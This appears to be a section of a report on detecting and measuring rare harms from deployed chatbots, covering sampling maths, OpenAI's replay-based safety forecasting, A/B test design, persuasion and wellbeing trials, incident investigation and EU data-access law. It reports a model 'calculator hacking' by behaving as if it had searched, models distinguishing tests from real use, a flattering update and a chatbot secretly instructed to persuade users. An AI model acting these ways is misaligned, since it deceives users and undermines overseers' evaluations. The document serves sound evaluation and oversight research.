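Suppose a harm occurs in one conversation out of 10,000. A randomly chosen conversation has a 0.9999 chance of being free of it, so n of them have a 0.9999^n chance of all being free of it. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, that number has to fall to 5%:

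> 0.9999^n = 0.05
>
> n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

An investigator therefore needs about 30,000 conversations. For any rare harm, the answer is roughly three divided by its rate.

Finding one case is much easier than detecting a trend. A sample of 30,000 contains three cases on average. If next month's sample contains six, the harm may have doubled, but even at the old rate, chance would produce six or more cases about 8% of the time.

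The calculation also assumes that the investigator recognises every case. If the detection software catches only half of them, the investigator would need about 60,000 conversations. If it catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, someone would have to sort through about 300 false alarms to find the three real cases.

The chance of finding a rare harm also depends on whether investigators sample conversations or users. Suppose every user has ten conversations, and the harm affects one user in 10,000 but occurs in all ten of that person's conversations. Drawing 30,000 conversations at random gives a 95% chance of finding a case. Choosing 3,000 users at random and reading all ten conversations of each gives only a 26% chance. But investigators need whole histories to see how a harm develops from one conversation to the next.

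In a Clio study of 250,000 conversations, the harm would occur about 25 times. If Clio discarded clusters of fewer than 50, those cases could not form a cluster of their own, and the researchers might never learn of them.

### Replaying conversations before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, details OpenAI's method for testing a model on past conversations. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. DelusionEval replayed conversations that had gone wrong, but OpenAI's sample is random, so the researchers can forecast how common a problem will be. After the release, they check the forecast by applying the same graders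 to real traffic.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's older tests, based on prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. But many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, replaying was no more accurate on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor.

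The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Much of the error remained, which pointed to differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

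For the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. OpenAI updated system prompts during these periods, and users may have changed what they asked, so a company that compared only its models' weights could miss much of the variation.

Replaying also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it classified 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests.

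The method is harder to use with agents, which edit files and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the systems' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original run, the relevant code and past responses, a third model trying to pick out the real run did little better than chance.

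Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat instead, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to identify some of the larger problems.

Like DelusionEval, these replays cannot show how the user would react. They also rely on the past mix of requests. Replaying requests from early December 2025 could have shown how readily Grok would undress people in photographs, but not that such requests would multiply at New Year. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a replay of one million conversations would also probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million, and by the calculation above it would have only about a 10% chance of including one.

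### Staged releases and comparison groups

In a staged release, a company first gives a new model to a small random group and expands only if nothing goes wrong. This can catch a sudden fault. But if everyone has the new version after a week, nobody is left on the old one to compare against when slower effects appear. The company could instead keep a random 1% of users on the old version for six months.

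A longer test would also have to measure the relevant harms. OpenAI's A/B test of its flattering update showed that users liked the update and came back more often. Running the same test for six months would have revealed little about false beliefs or dependence unless OpenAI had also asked users about them.

A harmful version of a system can look safe if the people it distresses stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people are assigned to each of two versions, and 100 in each group are distressed. If the new version drives away 50 of its distressed users, only 5.3% of those who remain are distressed (50 of 950), compared with 10% in the other group. The company therefore has to follow up with everyone it assigned to either version, including those who quit.

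A long comparison can also become unethical if one version turns out to be dangerous. The company should decide before the experiment what evidence would make it stop.

### When users influence each other

An ordinary A/B test assumes that the version one person gets does not affect anyone else, which is often false on a social platform. Suppose a platform tests a button for editing other people's photos with AI, though users can also request edits without it. If nobody has the button, there is one harmful request a day per 1,000 users. Having the button adds two. Seeing other people's edits adds as many as four more, in proportion to the share of people a user sees who have the button.

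| Who gets the button | Requests from people with it | Requests from people without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of users | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Everyone in a random half of communities | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 6 |

Giving the button to everyone would raise the rate from one to seven. The ordinary test measures only a third of this increase, because people without the button see the edits and copy the idea. Randomising whole communities measures all of it, provided that people see only posts from their own community. If a fifth of the posts they saw came from the whole platform, the rate would be 6.6 in communities with the button and 1.4 in those without it, so the test would measure an increase of 5.2.

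An ordinary test can also exaggerate an effect. If a platform ranks half of its writers higher and they take readers from the other half, the boost will appear to help them a lot, though boosting everyone might change nothing.

Randomising communities makes the results less precise, since people in the same community tend to resemble each other. If 5% of the variation between people is due to differences between communities of 100, a test on 10,000 users is about as precise as an individually randomised test on

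> 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.05) ≈ 1,680

users.

Users of a private chatbot influence each other less directly, but retraining can still connect them. If a company trains both versions on everyone's ratings, users of the new version help shape the old one. To prevent this, the company could leave the old version's weights unchanged during the comparison. To study the retraining loop, it could instead retrain each version only on its own users' ratings.

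### Measuring effects over weeks

Platform data and experiments can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, combines the two. OpenAI's team used automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional engagement in nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions, and surveyed some users. The MIT team ran a four-week randomised trial with nearly 1,000 people, testing different versions of ChatGPT and types of conversation.

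In the platform data, emotional engagement was rare overall. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, it was common only in a small group, whose members were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

In the trial, a more engaging voice did not leave people worse off than a neutral voice or text. Voice modes were associated with better wellbeing when people used them briefly and worse wellbeing when they used them for long periods each day, but the trial could not show that longer daily use caused the worse outcomes. Both studies relied on self-reports and covered only English conversations with adults in the United States.

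Outside researchers can run an experiment without a company's data if they build the product themselves. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited registered voters from three US states to use a chatbot service the researchers ran. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

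| Shift towards the chatbot's side | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for paying $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The confidence interval for the one-point shift includes zero. The attitude scale, which combines three questions, is more precise, but even there the covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero.

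Much of the intended exposure to persuasion over the eight weeks never happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's service, and by the end the share had reached 60%.

More exposure did not produce a larger effect either. Velez and colleagues replayed people's earlier conversations with the covert instructions to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect.

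The effect may have faded between conversations. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the preceding week. This evidence is only tentative, because the researchers chose the comparison after the experiment and people with a more recent opening may have differed in other ways.

Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might change more minds per conversation but lose more users.

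These results do not show that long exposure is harmless. The seven-week experiment on X's feed found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in political attitudes, so the number of weeks is a poor measure of how much people are influenced. The covert chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about basic income in conversations where it came up, far less than a delusional user may hear about a favourite theory in one evening. The chatbot experiment was also too small to detect rare harms. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey, so a crisis affecting one user in 1,000 would be expected about once among them.

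Data donation can provide the individual histories that such averages leave out. The study of 19 people's delusional conversations used donated logs, but people who volunteer their logs may differ from other users. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking everyone in a randomised experiment to share their logs, then checking whether those who agreed differed from those who refused.

### Investigating an incident

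Before investigating what caused a harm, an AI company can save the exact model version, the full context, the settings and any filters, just as plane crash investigators first secure the flight recorders. The company may otherwise replace all of these within days. Investigators then build a timeline and identify each safeguard that could have prevented the harm. They can test possible causes by replaying the incident with one thing changed, as xAI did when it removed instructions from Grok's context.

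Technical records may not be enough to explain a harm. Chen and Metcalf's *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* describes a British coal mine that installed large new machines after the Second World War. The machines should have raised output, but the miners were unhappy and slowed down. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute watched and interviewed the miners, and found that the machines had broken up small teams whose members took pride in competing with one another. An engineer who examined only the machinery would have found nothing wrong. An investigator of ChatGPT's flattering update would similarly need to ask OpenAI's staff why their doubts did not stop the release.

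An investigation of one incident cannot show how common the problem is. Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was, and investigators may stop at the first plausible cause, especially if it suits the company that controls the evidence. Publishing the replay results would let outsiders check whether the supposed cause made a difference.

### What the law lets outsiders see

Outsiders' strongest legal route to company records is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It gives researchers access to public data, such as posts, and lets academics vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study "systemic risks". These include harm to elections, children and mental wellbeing (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

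The rules for internal data have applied since 29 October 2025, as Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025) reported. According to Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*, regulators have 80 working days to assess an application and prepare a formal request, and the company can then propose changes to it.

Regulators had received 49 data access applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, that they had approved none by mid-September. Researchers have also asked for data on platforms' A/B tests, which would be especially valuable because they contain the comparisons that ordinary usage records lack.

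In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to the Act's strictest rules, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Researchers will then have a legal way to obtain ChatGPT's internal data, but not data from chatbots that have not been designated.

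The main enforcement case concerns public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 it approved X's plan to correct the violations, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will join X's case challenging the fine.

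Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include incidents that lead directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until 2 August 2026. Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act gives academics no general right to study company logs.

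A duty to report incidents works best for events with a date and an identifiable victim. A user's suicide may qualify, but a gradual narrowing of people's tastes probably would not. The Digital Services Act's annual risk assessments are better suited to slow harms, as long as companies look for them.

### Combining logs and inspection

Suppose a company finds in its logs that its chatbot endorses false claims twice as often when users mention that they are lonely. The model may be responding to the mention of loneliness, or to a difference in how lonely users argue. To find out, researchers could take several hundred of these conversations, delete the mention of loneliness and run the same weights on both versions. If the model endorses fewer false claims without it, they could look for the features whose activity changed most. They could then suppress those features in new conversations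 and check whether the model endorses fewer false claims there too.

This would test a mechanism on real users' messages instead of questions invented in a laboratory. It still would not show that suppressing the features helps anyone, since lonely users might rephrase a claim until the chatbot agreed, or switch to another chatbot. To find out, the company would have to give the repaired model to a random group of users and compare their beliefs with those of users who kept the old one.

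Researchers can also start inside the model and use what they find to search the logs. Suppose they build a probe that flags 1% of all conversations, and these contain 80% of the cases of a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. The rate among flagged conversations is

> 0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.8%

or one in 125. A random sample of about 370 flagged conversations would give a 95% chance of finding a case, compared with 30,000 drawn from the whole service. The company would have to run the probe on every conversation, either during use or later with the saved context and the same weights.

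Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach to rare failures: researchers sample more heavily where they expect trouble, then correct for the oversampling. To make that correction, they also have to check conversations that the probe did not flag. In this example, those conversations contain the remaining 20% of cases, which are so rare among them that finding one would take a random sample of about 148,000. User complaints might reveal such a case sooner, and researchers could then examine the model's activations to find out why the probe missed it.
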